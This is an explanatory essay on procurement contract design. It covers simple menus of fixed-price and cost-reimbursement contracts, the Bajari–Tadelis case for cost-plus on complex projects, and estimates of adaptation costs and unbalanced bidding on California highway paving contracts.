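Kang and Miller (2015) report in *Winning by Default* that US federal agencies awarded about 43% of their contracts in 2004–2012 with limited competition or none, and that a single bid was not uncommon even when anyone could compete. Agencies are most likely to overpay with a fixed price in these cases, provided the contractor knows more about its costs than the agency does.

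### How much a simple menu achieves

A menu with a different contract for every possible cost is hard to write and harder to explain to a contracting officer. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, found that offering just two options, a fixed price or full reimbursement, gives the buyer at least three quarters of the gain that the best possible menu would bring over pure cost reimbursement.

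The figure assumes that the base cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 120. Reimbursement then costs the buyer 110 on average. A single fixed price also has to be 110, so that a contractor with a base cost of 120 can break even after its savings. If the buyer instead offers a choice between a fixed price of 100 and reimbursement, contractors with a base cost up to 110 take the fixed price and the rest choose reimbursement. Half of the time, the buyer pays 100 for a job that would have cost it 105 on average under reimbursement, so it saves an average of 2.5 across all jobs.

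The best possible menu would save 3.33. Under it, a contractor with a base cost of 100 makes 20 units of effort, and effort falls by one unit for each extra unit of base cost, reaching zero at 120. The two-option menu is a crude version of this, in which the cheaper half of contractors make full effort and the others make none.

| Offer | Average bill | Part of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | 110 | 0% |
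| One fixed price of 110 | 110 | 0% |
| Fixed price of 100, or reimbursement | 107.5 | 75% |
| Contractor's share of two thirds, or reimbursement | 107.04 | 89% |
| Best possible menu | 106.67 | 100% |

The fourth row comes from Chu and Sappington, in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, who replaced Rogerson's fixed price with a contract that shares costs and dropped his assumption that every base cost is equally likely. Rogerson's menu brings more than three quarters of the gain when low costs are more common, but it can do very badly when high costs are more common and the range is wide. Chu and Sappington's menu always brings more than 73% of the gain in the family of distributions they studied. An and Zhang (2018), in *Simple menus of cost-based contracts with monotone optimal effort*, found that the three-quarters result also depends on how the ideal effort changes with the contractor's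 cost.

These percentages can mislead, because they measure shares of a gain that may be tiny. In one of Chu and Sappington's worst cases for Rogerson's menu, his menu brings less than 20% of the gain and theirs brings more than 80%. Base costs in that example run from 100 to 200, and half of all jobs have a base cost above 184. The best possible menu saves the buyer only about 0.27 compared with cost-plus, on an average bill of 180. Rogerson's menu saves 0.05 and Chu and Sappington's saves 0.22. When the contractor's private knowledge matters this much more than its effort, no menu beats cost-plus by enough to be worth the trouble of writing it.

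### Why buyers rarely offer menus

Despite their apparent usefulness, menus are rare in practice, according to half a dozen surveys and studies that Escobar and Pulgar (2016) cite. Barbosa reports research by Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi on urban transport in France, where 24% of contracts were cost-plus. They found that Laffont and Tirole's theory did not explain why the form was so common. Local politics explained it better, including whether the left or the right governed and how much weight politicians gave to workers and to shareholders.

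The contracts that buyers do write also depart from the theory, in which the buyer's share rises with the final cost. Under a fixed-price incentive contract it falls, since the contractor bears every dollar beyond the point of total assumption. Chu and Sappington (2009), in *Procurement contracts*, showed that the theory can account for contracts like this with a small change, the assumption that the contractor finds it easier to cut costs when they start high than when they start low. That assumption is plausible for a badly run site but may not hold elsewhere.

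Some menus of contracts are hard to detect in procurement data. In construction, a "provisional sum" contract quotes a fixed price that the contractor can update by producing evidence of its costs. *Convertible Procurement Contracts* (2022) points out that the final deal looks like an ordinary fixed-price or cost-plus contract. Kang and Miller similarly model each proposal in negotiated federal awards as a choice from a menu of one fixed-price and one variable-price contract, but this is their assumption about how negotiations work, and agencies do not publish such menus. Open menus exist mainly in regulation. The consultancy Oxera, in *Menu regulation* (2018), describes a practical version that the UK has adopted for regulated companies.

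Buyers may also have good reasons to offer a single contract instead of a menu. In the example with two base costs, offering everybody one contract with a share of 0.75 brings the average bill to 99.4, which achieves half of the menu's saving over a fixed price. Escobar and Pulgar argue that when a contractor's effort and type are both hidden, a menu can give it new ways to game the buyer, so a fixed payment plus a fixed bonus may work better. According to *Simple contracts* (2022), a wider choice can hurt the buyer because a contractor that cares only about its average earnings always picks whatever pays it most.

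Barbosa instead argues that buyers share costs because one contractor serves many of them. A better repair method that the contractor develops for one city's trams also helps it in the next city, so each buyer bears the full cost of giving it strong incentives but gets only part of the benefit. All of them therefore settle for weak incentives. If this is right, the fact that cost sharing is widespread is poor evidence that the practice works, and a law requiring fixed prices can leave buyers as a group better off, provided the contractor has enough customers.

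### Measuring the cost

In the earlier example, auditing a shared-cost contract costs 2. The menu needs an audit only when the contractor chooses to share costs, which happens half of the time, so the buyer's average bill rises from 98.75 to 99.75, slightly below the 100 of a single fixed price. The single contract with a share of 0.75 needs an audit every time, which raises its cost to 101.4, more than the fixed price.

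Audits don't catch everything, so a contractor may pad its costs, for example by charging the job for equipment it uses elsewhere. A contractor that bears a share b of costs gets back 1 − b of every padded dollar, so its incentive to pad is strongest under cost-plus and absent under a fixed price. Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, found that the best contract tolerates some padding by high-cost firms because this reduces the rent that low-cost firms can demand. When audits are costly, the low-cost firms in their model work under a fixed price and don't pad. Their result has the same form as Laffont and Tirole's, with fixed prices for efficient firms, but sharing costs saves less than a model with perfect accounts would suggest.

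### Knowing the odds

To set the terms of a menu, the buyer needs to know how likely each base cost is. Suppose it believes low and high base costs are equally likely and offers the choice between a fixed price of 95 and a half share. If the true chance of a low base cost is one third, the average bill is 100, the same as with one fixed price. If it is one in ten, the average bill is 101.75, and the buyer would have paid less with one fixed price.

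The recorded costs of past cost-plus contracts are a fair guide to base costs, and *Payoff implications of incentive contracting* (2021) treats them as a natural source for the buyer's estimate. An agency that has bought the same service on cost-plus terms for years is well placed to design a menu of contracts, or simply to set a good fixed price, but an agency buying something new has no such record.

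The buyer also needs to know how hard it is for the contractor to save money, and past cost-plus contracts can't show this because contractors weren't trying to save. *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement* (Garrett, 2014) studies a buyer who can't even assign probabilities to the contractor's willingness to cut costs. Rogerson's menu, which offers a fixed price or cost reimbursement, minimizes the highest expected payment such a buyer could face. This may be the best argument for the two-option menu because it doesn't assume a convenient distribution of costs, though it does assume that the buyer cares only about the worst case.

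### Keeping to the deal

A menu also works only if the buyer does not renegotiate the contract after signing. Once a contractor has chosen the half share, the buyer knows that its base cost is 110. The job then costs the buyer 102.5, but a fixed price of 100 would leave the contractor just as well off, so the buyer would gain by proposing a switch. A low-cost contractor that expects this will also choose the half share, wait for the new offer and earn 10 instead of 5. To prevent this, the buyer would have to offer 100 at the start, which would eliminate the benefit of the menu.

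Executive Order 14402 tells US agencies to attempt this kind of switch on their largest contracts. It may save money on contracts already under way, because those contractors chose their terms before they knew about the order. But contractors that sign shared-cost contracts from now on can expect a later fixed-price offer, so the efficient ones have a reason to hide their low costs until the offer comes.

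## The case for reimbursing costs on complex work

Sharing costs helps a buyer that can describe a job but does not know what it should cost. On complex work, neither side may know at signing what the job will involve. When the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles during construction of the Getty Museum, the builders learned that they had to make substantial changes to the structure. Earthquakes are common there, so the event was foreseeable. But as Chakravarty and MacLeod (2008) point out in *Contracting in the Shadow of the Law*, it is costly to learn in detail what an earthquake would do to a particular building.

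The main economic argument for cost-plus contracts rests on the cost of changing plans after the contract is signed. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, argue that a buyer has to weigh the contractor's incentive to save money against the cost of renegotiating when the plans prove wrong.

### The buyer's two decisions

In their model, the buyer decides how much of the design to write before work starts and which contract to use. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003) condense the model into four steps in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*.

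1. The buyer plans. A complete design would list every instruction the contractor could need, and a more complex project needs more of them. The buyer writes a fraction t of the list. This fraction is the completeness of the design.
2. The buyer chooses a fixed price or cost-plus. The work costs less to produce under a fixed price.
3. The contractor builds. With probability t, the design works and the buyer gets the project's full value under either contract.
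4. With probability 1 − t, the design fails somewhere and the two sides have to adapt it. The buyer then gets less than the full value, and it loses more under a fixed price than under cost-plus.

The buyer picks the contract and the completeness that give the largest value of

t × (full value) + (1 − t) × (value after a change) − production cost − planning cost

Planning costs more as a design becomes more complete, and the cost rises faster on complex projects. Taking a design from 80% to 90% complete costs much more for a hospital than for a garage.

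The loss in the fourth step arises because the contractor knows what a change would cost by the time one is necessary, and the buyer does not. Neither side knows this at signing. Suppose a change is worth 40 to the buyer and costs the contractor either 10 or 30, with equal probability. Under a fixed price, the contractor doesn't have to make the change, so the buyer must offer to pay extra for it. The contractor would always accept 30, which leaves the buyer a gain of 10. It would accept 10 only if its cost is 10, which leaves the buyer an average gain of 15. The buyer therefore offers 10, and half of the time it goes without a change that was worth more than it would have cost. Under cost-plus, the buyer orders the change, reimburses the 10 or 30, and gains 20 on average.

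Real renegotiations also bring delays and legal fees. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimates adaptation costs at about 10% of the winning bid on highway paving contracts.

### A worked example

Suppose that producing a project costs 100 under a fixed price and 110 under cost-plus, the same totals as in the effort rule. A change adds 25 under a fixed price and 5 under cost-plus. The 5 is disruption that happens under any contract, such as tearing out finished work, and the other 20 is haggling and delay. (Bajari and Tadelis assume that cost-plus absorbs changes with no such loss, so the 5 makes the example a little harder on cost-plus.) Planning costs k × t²/2, where k measures complexity. The buyer's expected totals are

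- fixed price: 100 + 25 × (1 − t) + k × t²/2
- cost-plus: 110 + 5 × (1 − t) + k × t²/2

A small increase in t costs the buyer k × t per unit and saves 25 per unit under a fixed price, so the buyer stops planning at t = 25/k, or at 1 if k is below 25. Under cost-plus it saves only 5 per unit, so the buyer stops at t = 5/k. Putting these values into the totals gives 125 − 312.5/k for the fixed price and 115 − 12.5/k for cost-plus, which are equal at k = 30.

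| Complexity k | Completeness, fixed price | Total, fixed price | Completeness, cost-plus | Total, cost-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 0.5 | 113.75 |
| 25 | 1 | 112.5 | 0.2 | 114.5 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 114.6 | 0.17 | 114.6 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 118.75 | 0.1 | 114.75 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 121.9 | 0.05 | 114.9 |

The cost-plus total hardly changes as complexity rises, because the buyer doesn't rely on the plan. The fixed-price total rises by about 17 from the top row to the bottom. At k = 25, the fixed-price buyer spends 12.5 on planning to make sure the design never changes, and still pays less in total than under cost-plus. At k = 50, the fixed-price buyer spends 6.25 on planning and still has a 50% chance of a design change that costs 25.

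At any k of 25 or more, the fixed-price buyer is five times as likely to get the design right and spends 25 times as much on planning. Bajari and colleagues cite a 1986 survey of buyers and contractors on 36 building projects, in which respondents similarly said that fixed prices required more investment in design. They also said that the two sides agreed on changes more easily under cost-plus.

The switch to cost-plus at k = 30 depends on the other numbers. If strong competition among bidders brought the fixed-price production cost down from 100 to 96, the two contracts would tie at k = 50 instead. If it fell to 90, the fixed-price contract would be cheaper at every level of complexity, because the saving on production would then be 20, as large as the extra cost of a change. Cost-plus is therefore the better choice only if the job is complex and the contractor's extra effort under a fixed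 price saves less than a renegotiation wastes.

### What the model predicts

The main result of the 2001 article, shown in the table, is that buyers prefer cost-plus to fixed-price contracts when a project is more complex. In a 1999 draft with the same title, Bajari and Tadelis also found that cost-plus is better when finishing early is more valuable. That fits the example, where renegotiating under a fixed price costs more if the site stands idle in the meantime.

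The 2003 version adds a result about competition. Bajari and colleagues assume that fixed-price contracts are auctioned and cost-plus contracts are negotiated, because competition on the fee can be worse than no competition. Efficient firms have better offers elsewhere and therefore ask for higher fees, so the lowest fee may come from the firm with the highest costs. On these assumptions, more complex projects are more likely to be negotiated, and having more available bidders makes an auction more attractive.

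They tested both predictions with data on roughly 4,100 private non-residential building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Owners negotiated with a chosen contractor on nearly half of the projects and used open bidding on 18%. They were more likely to negotiate when the project was more expensive, had more floor area or involved more kinds of work, such as plumbing and electrical wiring. They were less likely to negotiate when local construction was slow and contractors were easier to find.

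This support is limited because the data do not record the form of contract or how any project turned out. For the form of contract, the researchers relied on industry accounts that most negotiated contracts are cost-plus and nearly all auctioned ones are fixed-price. They also acknowledge another reason to negotiate complex work, which is to use the contractor's knowledge while the plans are still in draft. An auction discourages bidders from sharing that knowledge, since a bidder who spots a flaw that will later bring it $1 million in profitable changes has an incentive to keep quiet and bid low. The researchers could test one rival explanation, that few firms are big enough to bid on large projects, and it failed because larger projects attracted more bidders.

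Public buyers used competitive bidding for 97% of their building projects in the same data. The 2003 paper concluded that they were losing efficiency on complex projects, and its abstract said that auctions "perform poorly" on such work. The published version, *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009), softened this to "may perform poorly". *Public procurement design* (Tadelis, 2012) still argued for giving public agencies more of the tools that private buyers use.

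### Why not a contract in between

A contract between the two extremes looks attractive here too, since a half share brought three quarters of the gain from effort. In *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, a later draft, Bajari and Tadelis (2000) claimed to show when the two simple contracts beat other incentive contracts, and offered this as the reason the simple ones are so common. In the abstract of the 2001 article, they mention only a brief discussion of how the simple contracts "might be preferred".

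In the example, producing the project costs 102.5 under a half share. At k = 30, where the fixed price and cost-plus tie at 114.6, the half share has a lower total than both if a change costs less than about 16.8 under it. If a change costs 15, halfway between its cost under cost-plus and under a fixed price, the half share totals 113.75. If a change costs 25, as it does under a fixed price, the half share totals 117.1, more than either alternative.

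The realistic figure depends on where the adaptation cost comes from. Under a shared-cost contract, each change means agreeing on a new target cost. A contractor with a half share that talks the target up by 10 gains only 5, so it has half as much reason to fight as a contractor on a fixed price. But drawing up estimates, holding meetings and waiting cost about as much whether the contractor bears a tenth of the costs or all of them. If most of the adaptation cost comes from these steps, a buyer using an intermediate contract bears nearly the full cost of renegotiating for only part of the savings, and would do better with either a fixed price or full reimbursement.

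McAfee and McMillan found that cost-plus is never the best contract, but they assumed that firms bid on work that does not change and that each firm knows its own expected cost. In the Bajari-Tadelis model, nobody has private knowledge at signing, and if the contractor bears any share of the cost, the price has to be renegotiated when the design changes.

At k = 50, if the cost of a change rises linearly from 5 to 25 as b goes from 0 to 1, the best share is one sixth. The total is then 114.58, against 114.75 for cost-plus, so McAfee and McMillan's conclusion barely holds. A fixed cost of more than about 0.2 each time the parties reopen the target would reverse it. But a difference of 0.17 on a bill of 115 is too small to mean much, so on complex work a contract with a small contractor's share costs nearly the same as plain cost-plus.

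### Making it in-house

In their drafts, Bajari and Tadelis extended the argument to whether an organization should make a product itself or buy it, and concluded that making it is better when the product is more complex. The same trade-off applies. A city's own road crew doesn't keep what it saves, so it has little reason to economize, but a manager can send it to a different street without a new contract. An outside firm on a fixed price has more reason to economize but is harder to redirect.

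Two studies cited in Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2008) offer some evidence for this. Jonathan Levin and Steven Tadelis found that local governments tend to provide services in-house when contracting for them is complex. Sharon Novak and Scott Stern found that in the car industry, the quality of components made in-house rose over the product's life while the quality of outsourced ones stayed roughly constant, as one would expect if outside suppliers resist changes.

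Tirole warns that causation may also run the other way. A company that makes its own parts has no supplier to guard against, so it has less reason to think a design through in advance. It will make more mistakes at the start and correct more of them later, so its quality will improve faster. Finding vague specifications inside integrated firms therefore doesn't show that the vagueness made them integrate.

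### Agreeing in advance how to price changes

The whole argument for cost-plus depends on renegotiation under a fixed price being expensive. Chakravarty and MacLeod object that the parties can reduce that expense. In Bajari and Tadelis's model, the parties choose how the contractor is paid but not how they will handle changes, whereas real construction contracts contain many provisions for changes.

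*Construction Contracts* (Chakravarty and MacLeod, 2006), an earlier version of their work, gives the example of an owner who agrees to pay $5,000 to have a house painted bright pink. The owner values the result at $8,000. The painter buys $1,000 of paint and expects to spend $3,000 on labor. The owner then learns that local rules allow only light grey, which is worth $7,000 to the owner, and that a pink house would bring a $10,000 fine.

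If a court would enforce the contract to the letter, the painter could insist on painting the house pink, and the owner would lose $7,000. They would then renegotiate to paint it grey. If they split the gain equally, the painter would end up $5,000 ahead and the owner $3,000 behind. (The paper prints $3,500 and −$1,500, which do not match an equal split of its starting figures.) Under the usual American construction terms, the owner has the right to change the color and pays for the second lot of paint, so each side ends up $1,000 ahead.

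The standard forms published by the American Institute of Architects work this way. They divide decisions between the two sides according to who cares about the result:

- The buyer can order additional work, and the price rises by its verified cost. If the two disagree about the cost, the buyer can direct the contractor to start anyway and leave the price for later, in court if necessary.
- The buyer can make minor changes within the scope of the project, such as moving an electrical outlet, without paying anything.
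- The contractor decides how to do the work, including its methods and the order of tasks.

The first rule amounts to a small cost-plus contract inside a fixed-price one. Bidders can allow for the free minor changes by quoting more for a sloppy design than for a careful one, which gives the buyer a reason to plan. Chakravarty and MacLeod show that such terms can produce the right amounts of both planning and cost-cutting effort, which neither a fixed-price nor a cost-plus contract achieves in the Bajari-Tadelis model.

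In the worked example, a clause that cut the cost of a change under a fixed price from 25 to 5 would make the fixed price 10 cheaper than cost reimbursement at every level of complexity. At k = 50, a smaller cut would be enough, because the fixed price is cheaper whenever a change costs less than about 18.

The weak point is verifying the cost. Chakravarty and MacLeod assume that courts and buyers can observe what a change costs, because the contract forms require the contractor to keep proper records and the law does not let it claim for needlessly expensive methods. Bajari and Tadelis assume that the buyer can't observe it. Working under fixed-price and cost-reimbursement terms at once also gives a contractor a reason to book hours from the original job to the change, because the buyer reimburses only the hours booked to the change. An auditor can catch this where the two kinds of work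 are easy to tell apart, as with a new wing on a building. It is much harder to catch in software, where the same programmers may work on the same code for both purposes in one afternoon.

Chakravarty and MacLeod also find that when planning brings too little benefit to be worth doing, the buyer should skip it and reimburse costs. Planning and cost-cutting effort make each other more worthwhile, since a contractor has little reason to work out a cheaper way to build a wall that the buyer will probably move. This strengthens the case for cost-plus on very complex jobs. If a fixed price saves 10 in production only when the design doesn't change, the fixed-price total at k = 50 rises from 118.75 to 122.75, while the cost-plus total stays at 114.75.

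### When planning is a waste

Buyers plan more when they use fixed-price contracts, but Tirole shows that some of this planning can be wasteful.

In his model, a buyer and seller start from a standard design that may or may not be right. Before signing, the buyer can pay to look for flaws. If the buyer finds none and one turns up later, the seller can correct it, but at a price that includes a share of what the correction is worth to the buyer. Correcting the flaw late uses real resources, but the seller's share of the gain is only a transfer, so money spent on avoiding it produces no joint gain.

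Suppose the design has a 50% chance of being flawed. An uncorrected flaw costs the buyer 40. Correcting it costs the seller 10, and the two sides split the gain of 30 equally, so the buyer pays 25 for the correction and the seller makes 15 in extra profit. Before signing, the buyer can spend 10q² on a search that finds any flaw with probability q.

For the two sides together, the only benefit of searching harder is a better chance of avoiding the correction cost of 10, and the best q is 0.25. The buyer also wants to avoid paying the seller's extra profit of 15. A seller that expects a chance at that profit will sign for a lower price, which reduces the buyer's incentive to search, but not by enough to bring q down to 0.25. The buyer chooses a q of about 0.45 and spends 2.0 on the search instead of 0.6, which raises the combined cost of searching and correcting from about 4.4 to about 4.8.

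In general, Tirole finds that contracts are too complete when flaws are costly to live with and cheap to correct. They are not complete enough when correcting a flaw costs nearly as much as living with it, because the seller then has little extra profit to gain from the correction, and the buyer bears the whole cost of looking for flaws while the seller shares the benefit. Competition among sellers before signing does not fix this, because the buyer worries just as much about being overcharged afterwards.

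Preparing such contracts is expensive. Tirole reports that negotiating the London Underground's public-private partnership cost £180 million, not counting the bidders' own costs. On similar deals for the UK's National Health Service, outside advisers alone cost about 3.7% of the project's value on average.

Chakravarty and MacLeod are more optimistic about planning largely because their bidders can see how carefully the buyer has planned. Careful planning then lowers the bids, which rewards the buyer for doing exactly as much of it as is useful. In Tirole's model, the seller can't see how carefully the buyer has planned. Contractors bidding from a full set of drawings are probably closer to Chakravarty and MacLeod's bidders, and a software firm reading a 40-page statement of requirements is closer to Tirole's seller.

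### Trust and supervision

A cost-plus contractor may hold down its costs because it wants the next job or because the buyer is watching, but the Bajari-Tadelis model leaves out both reasons. Bajari and colleagues assume that even the most reputable contractor has higher production costs under cost-plus than any contractor has under a fixed price, an assumption they call "extreme". They also find that negotiated projects tend to go to larger and more experienced contractors, which suggests that private owners use reputation in place of a financial incentive.

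If the hope of repeat work lowered the cost-plus production cost from 110 to 105, cost-plus would become the cheaper contract at a complexity of about 19 instead of 30. But the same hope makes a contractor less inclined to exploit changes under a fixed price. If a trusted contractor's changes cost 15 instead of 25, the fixed-price total at k = 50 is 112.75, less than the 114.75 under ordinary cost-plus. Trust makes both contracts cheaper and doesn't clearly favor either.

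Governments are also less able to use the prospect of future work to keep contractors cooperative. In *An Institutional Theory of Public Contracts*, Spiller and Jacobs describe private parties as adapting without formal renegotiation for as long as the relationship is worth keeping, while public contracts follow rigid procedures. An agency that has to open each job to all bidders can't credibly promise the next one to a contractor that behaves well on this one, so it is more exposed to overspending under cost-plus and to haggling under a fixed price.

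Supervision works without a long relationship, but it costs money and takes skill. According to eCampusOntario's *Construction Pricing and Contracting*, an owner can let a trusted contractor start before the detailed plans are ready, but the owner's staff must be able to evaluate its proposals and monitor its work. If supervision costs 2, as auditing did in the earlier example, and saves nothing, the threshold for switching to cost-plus rises from k = 30 to k = 37.5. Supervision that saves more than 2 pays for itself. An agency without competent staff pays the higher production cost and can't tell a necessary change from a padded one.

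### Buyers who plan too little

Another objection is that cost-plus makes buyers lazy. The buyer in the example writes a tenth of the instructions at k = 50, and a careless one might write none. That would hardly matter in the example, where the total with no planning is 115, only 0.25 above the best a cost-plus buyer can do.

The more serious danger is that under cost-plus a buyer can request changes the project doesn't need. Bajari and Tadelis treat every change as necessary, but an official who pays from the agency's budget and doesn't have to negotiate a price may approve additions that are worth less than they cost. If these wasted 5 on a job with k = 50, the cost-plus total would rise to 119.75, and the fixed price would be cheaper. Having to negotiate every change discourages unnecessary ones, though it is wasteful when the change is needed.

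The 2026 order exempts categories of complex work, such as research and pre-production development, whether or not the agency has the staff to supervise a cost-plus contractor or the discipline to refuse pointless changes. Two agencies buying equally complex systems could reasonably choose different contracts because they differ in either respect.

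## What it costs to change a contract after award

The case for cost-plus on complex work assumes that changing a fixed-price contract is expensive. Boston's Big Dig, which rebuilt the main highway through the city, is the usual example of how much can change. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari and colleagues) reports that 12,000 changes to more than 150 design and construction contracts led to $1.6 billion in overruns. The designers worked from maps that left out the Fleet Center, a large arena, and showed open ground where the contractor was supposed to lay utility lines. The Boston Globe traced about $1.1 billion of the overruns to deficient designs. Of that, $737 million was for labor and materials because of incomplete drawings, and $357 million was due to site conditions that differed from the drawings.

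These figures don't measure what the changes themselves cost. Utility lines have to go around an arena whether or not the drawings show it, so part of the $1.6 billion paid for work that Boston would have needed anyway. Adaptation costs are the extra it paid for disrupted schedules, haggling and disputes. To measure them, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis needed many similar jobs with full records of how each one changed, and they found such jobs in California.

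### How California pays for paving

The study covers 414 paving contracts that Caltrans, the state's transportation department, awarded in 1999 and 2000. The average winning bid was $3.2 million, and an average of 4.7 firms bid for each job.

Caltrans buys paving at unit prices. Its engineers list the items a job needs, 33 on average, and estimate the quantity of each. Each bidder names a unit price for every item. Caltrans multiplies the prices by the estimated quantities, and the lowest total normally wins. Caltrans then pays the winner's unit prices for the quantities the job actually uses. The contractor bears any rise in its cost per ton of asphalt, as it would under a fixed price, and the state pays for any extra tons.

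Three kinds of change can move the payment away from this formula:

- **Adjustments.** If the quantity of an item differs from the estimate by 25% or more, the two sides can renegotiate what Caltrans pays for it. If a job used 10,000 more tons of asphalt than planned, at $25 a ton, Caltrans might demand $20,000 off the additional $250,000.
- **Extra work.** A crew hired to resurface two miles of road may find that the ground underneath is unstable, so that it has to dig out some sections and add gravel. The two sides negotiate a change order, and if they can't agree, the dispute may go to arbitration or to court.
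- **Deductions.** Caltrans can withhold money for late or substandard work. Contractors often reply that Caltrans's own plans caused the problem.

On average, Caltrans paid $155,000, or 4.8%, more than the winning bid, and on some jobs it paid over 50% more. Adjustments added an average of $135,000 per contract and extra work added $207,000, while deductions took off $10,000. The total rose by only $155,000 because contractors used less of the listed items than the engineers had estimated, which saved about $178,000.

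### Bidding on the engineers' mistakes

A contractor that spots an error in the estimated quantities can profit from it without raising its total bid. Bajari and colleagues give an example in which the engineers estimate that a job needs 25,000 tons of asphalt, 10,000 square yards of sidewalk and 50 rumble strips. One contractor would normally charge $25 for a ton of asphalt, $9 for a square yard of sidewalk and $5 for a rumble strip, for a total of $715,250. After studying the plans, it expects the job to use 30,000 tons of asphalt and only 7,000 square yards of sidewalk.

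The contractor cuts its unit price for sidewalk by $4 and raises its unit price for asphalt by $1.60. At the estimated quantities, each change is worth $40,000, so they cancel out. At the quantities the contractor expects, it gives up $28,000 on the sidewalk and gains $48,000 on the asphalt.

| Bid | Asphalt, per ton | Sidewalk, per square yard | Total bid | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
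| Normal prices | $25.00 | $9.00 | $715,250 | $813,250 |
| Unbalanced | $26.60 | $5.00 | $715,250 | $833,250 |
| Fully unbalanced | $28.60 | $0 | $715,250 | $858,250 |

The paper's expected payments for the first two rows are $500 too high. The second row is an unbalanced bid, one with unusually high prices on items the bidder expects to overrun and unusually low prices on items it expects to underrun. The third row is an extreme case. Susan Athey and Jonathan Levin noted in a 2001 study of timber auctions that a bidder who doesn't mind risk should set some prices at zero.

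Bidders rarely go that far. Athey and Levin attribute this to bidders' dislike of risk. After talking to highway contractors, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis concluded that Caltrans's rules matter more. Caltrans can reject a badly unbalanced bid as irregular, and its engineers can reopen the price of any item that overruns by more than 25%. They may also challenge the price of an item with a smaller overrun if that price is far from the going rate.

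Unbalanced bids don't necessarily cost the buyer much, because competition can pass the gain back to the buyer through lower bids. If a rival spots the same errors, it can charge $25.93 for asphalt and $5 for sidewalk, win with a bid of about $698,600, and still collect the $813,250 that the job would have paid at normal prices. The buyer loses when only one bidder has noticed the errors, or when the best paving firm loses the contract to a firm that is better at finding errors.

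The data contain some unbalanced bidding, but not much. Across about 65,000 unit prices, items that overran by 10% were priced about a quarter of a percent higher than they otherwise would have been. At that rate, the 20% asphalt overrun in the example would raise the price by about 13 cents, not $1.60. *Subcontracting and competitive bidding on incomplete procurement contracts*, a study of Caltrans bridge projects, also models how later revisions skew bids and proposes other auction rules to address this.

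### Inferring adaptation costs from bids

Contractors' accounts don't list time lost to arguments separately, so Bajari and colleagues inferred adaptation costs from the bids, using reasoning they explain in a 2007 version of the paper. Suppose a contractor expects Caltrans to pay it an extra $1,000 after award for no extra work. It can bid $1,000 less and earn the same profit, and if it doesn't, a rival will. Every dollar of expected extra profit should therefore lower the bid by a dollar. If the bid falls by less than that, or rises, the contractor must expect the payment to come with costs.

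The researchers valued each bid at the quantities the job actually used, so the cost of laying more asphalt than planned does not count as an adaptation cost. They compared bids on jobs that later had larger changes with bids on jobs that had smaller ones. The table has the estimates from their main regression.

| Later change of $1 | Effect on the bid if changes were costless | Estimated effect on the bid | Implied adaptation cost |
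|---|---|---|---|
| Upward adjustment | Down $1 | Up $1.84 | $2.84 |
| Downward adjustment | Up $1 | Up $3.80 | $2.80 |
| Extra work | Down $1 at most | Up $1.20 | $1.20 to $2.20 |
| Deduction | Up $1 | Up $7.36 | $6.36 |

The implied adaptation cost of extra work is a range because it depends on how much of the payment is profit. If the work costs the contractor as much as Caltrans pays for it, the contractor makes no profit on it and has no reason to lower its bid, so the adaptation cost is $1.20. If the payment were all profit, the adaptation cost would be $2.20.

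One of the researchers saw how expensive a small change can be while working on a road crew as a student. The crew was laying asphalt over an old concrete highway whose cracks were full of latex sealer. The hot asphalt made the sealer burst up through the fresh surface. Laborers had to clear thousands of cracks, mostly with hand tools, while trucks full of asphalt often waited for an hour. The contractor wanted to use machines, which left some sealer behind, but the state's engineers insisted on hand removal. The two sides argued at length over who should pay. More generally, a change can halve the amount of asphalt a crew lays in a day, doubling the length of the job and possibly its cost.

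Jobs with many changes may also be harder jobs. Bad ground raises a contractor's costs and also leads to change orders, so bids would be higher on such jobs even if nobody argued over the changes. To separate the two effects, the researchers used the identity of the Caltrans engineer who supervised each job. Some engineers order more changes or impose more deductions than others, and the engineer's identity explains 30 to 40% of the variation in later payments. If contractors bid more on jobs that go to such engineers, and those jobs are otherwise no harder, the changes themselves must be costly.

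This works only if Caltrans doesn't send particular engineers to the difficult jobs. Nearly every engineer worked in only one district, and the districts had similar shares of jobs with large changes. Engineers who had supervised more projects were no more likely to get jobs with many changes. These checks support the assumption, but the researchers acknowledge that no test can prove it.

With this correction, and a full model of how firms compete, the estimated adaptation cost per dollar of change is

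- $2.66 for upward adjustments
- $12.07 for downward adjustments
- $1.52 to $2.52 for extra work
- $8.71 for deductions

The figure for downward adjustments is four times the earlier one, but it has little effect on the total because these adjustments averaged only about $3,000 per contract.

The estimate that withholding a dollar causes $8.71 of haggling is hard to believe, and it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about $1.50 to $15.90. A deduction is probably a sign that the job went badly in several ways, and some of that cost would have arisen even if Caltrans had waived the deduction. The researchers suggest that Caltrans would want to use deductions sparingly if it believed the estimates. By the first regression's estimates, the median deduction of $6,118 leads contractors to add almost $40,000 to their bids beyond the deduction itself. But the threat of deductions also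 makes contractors finish on time, and the study doesn't measure what that is worth.

### How large the costs are

Adaptation costs average about 10% of the winning bid in the working paper and 7.5 to 14% in the article Bajari and colleagues published in 2014. By the working paper's lower estimate, they were below 2.5% of Caltrans's own cost estimate on the tenth of jobs where they were lowest, and above 46% on the tenth where they were highest. These figures exclude the time of the state's own staff.

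The published range is a better guide than the working paper's totals, which are inconsistent. The working paper's lower estimate is calculated by multiplying the amount of each kind of change by its cost per dollar. For the average changes, this gives roughly $800,000 per contract, or 25% of the average winning bid. Yet the paper reports a total of $189 million for all 414 contracts, which is about $457,000 per contract, or 14% of the average winning bid.

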